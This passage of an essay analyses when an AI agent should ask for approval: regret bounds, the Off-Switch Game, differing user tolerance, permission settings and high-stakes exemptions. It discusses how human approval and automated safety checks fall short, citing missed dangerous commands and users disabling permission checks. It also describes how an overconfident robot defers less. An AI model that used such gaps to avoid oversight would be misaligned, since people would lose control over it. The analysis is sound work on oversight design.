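| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 0.28 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

The share of rounds with a question eventually falls to zero, but very slowly when situations are complicated. The mentor also follows a fixed policy, so their answers don't get worse as they answer more questions, whereas Anthropic's testers were much worse after 50 prompts. And the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.

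The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so an agent that ruins its situation gets no credit for doing as well as it can afterwards. Plaut and colleagues keep questions and regret as separate objectives, rather than putting a price on questions, because "it is unclear how to choose the tradeoff parameter". A designer has the same difficulty in choosing a price.

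### Consulting someone who may be wrong

*Assistance games* are models in which a system tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. In one such model, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with three options. It can act at once, which is worth $U$ to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that they allow it, waiting gains

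$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

If the person always decides correctly, $\Delta$, like the value of information, is never negative, and for the same reason. $\Delta$ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the person.

Suppose a correct booking is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth −10, because the ticket is non-refundable. Cancelling before purchase is worth 0. The table shows how much the assistant gains by waiting for approval instead of buying the ticket immediately.

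| Chance that the booking is wrong | Gain if the traveller never errs | Gain if the traveller errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The price of asking is subtracted from these gains. Without a price, an assistant should consult a perfectly reliable traveller whenever it has any doubt. At a price of 0.84, it should stop asking once the chance of a wrong booking falls below 8.4%, or below 28.4% if the traveller is wrong 20% of the time. At a price of 3, it would never gain by consulting that less reliable traveller, however uncertain it was.

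For a belief about $U$ with a normal distribution, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the value of the action, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. Overconfidence makes $\sigma^2$ too small and therefore has much the same effect as too high a price. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error.

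A designer can't fix this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot built for an unknown customer and find that it is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it defer more but choose worse, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

The model also groups asking for approval together with leaving the off switch in place. Waiting for approval takes the person's attention, but leaving a working off switch in place doesn't, so a high penalty for asking questions is no reason to remove the switch.

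### Principals with different tolerance

People differ a lot in how often they want to be asked. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents wanted the agent to ask every time, while 20.6% approved requests by default. The 34 participants in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) tended to prefer assistants that asked before acting.

Suppose an assistant books separate trips for two colleagues. A question about the booking is worth 2 to each of them, but the burden of answering is 0.5 for the first and 3 for the second. If the assistant sets the price of asking at the average burden, 1.75, it asks both, and the total gain is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. If it sets a separate price for each colleague, it asks only the first and gains 1.5.

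If the two colleagues are travelling together, asking only the one who tolerates questions also causes the least annoyance. But when they disagree, the booking will follow that colleague's preferences, and the one who dislikes questions will lose influence. For important decisions, the assistant could ask both and let the less tolerant one choose when to answer.

Sometimes one person avoids a question and someone else suffers from the resulting mistake. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each action himself when the work touches other teams. Another engineer might leave auto mode on for that work too because it is more convenient for them, which would put their colleagues at risk.

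### Letting users choose the price

The main argument for letting users set the price of asking is that it represents the burden questions place on them. A setting that runs from "ask me often" to "ask me rarely" lets them do this without putting a number on their annoyance, and it limits the influence of the company's interests.

The main objection is that users notice the questions they are asked but not the mistakes that another question would have prevented. They may change the setting just after an annoying prompt and never revisit it. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many have also written rules that let the agent run any Python script, which allows it to do almost anything.

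More detailed settings may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that users wrote in advance with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and their own rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than either alternative. Participants set most rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. An assistant could instead show users a short list of decisions it made without asking, to read when convenient before changing the setting.

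### Exempting high-stakes questions

A designer can also have the system always ask about certain actions, whatever the price of asking. If the price is set too high, this rule still protects users where the consequences are worst, and it might require few questions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, although its own model classified the actions. The rule would also match what many people want. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

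However, the system has to recognise such actions. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script could delete anything. If the designer adds every potentially dangerous command to the list, users will soon face frequent prompts again. Waiting for an answer can also do irreversible harm, for example when a fare expires or a machine needs an immediate repair.

A question protects users only if they think about it, and even early in a session Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that an automated check is better than constant approvals, but points out that Anthropic's missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode doesn't offer an approval prompt for sending code or secrets to outsiders, so users have to leave the mode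 or run the command themselves.

Where possible, making the action reversible may be better. One of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes. An agent that moves old files to a recycle bin for 30 days can skip asking whether to delete them, as long as the user looks for them within that time.
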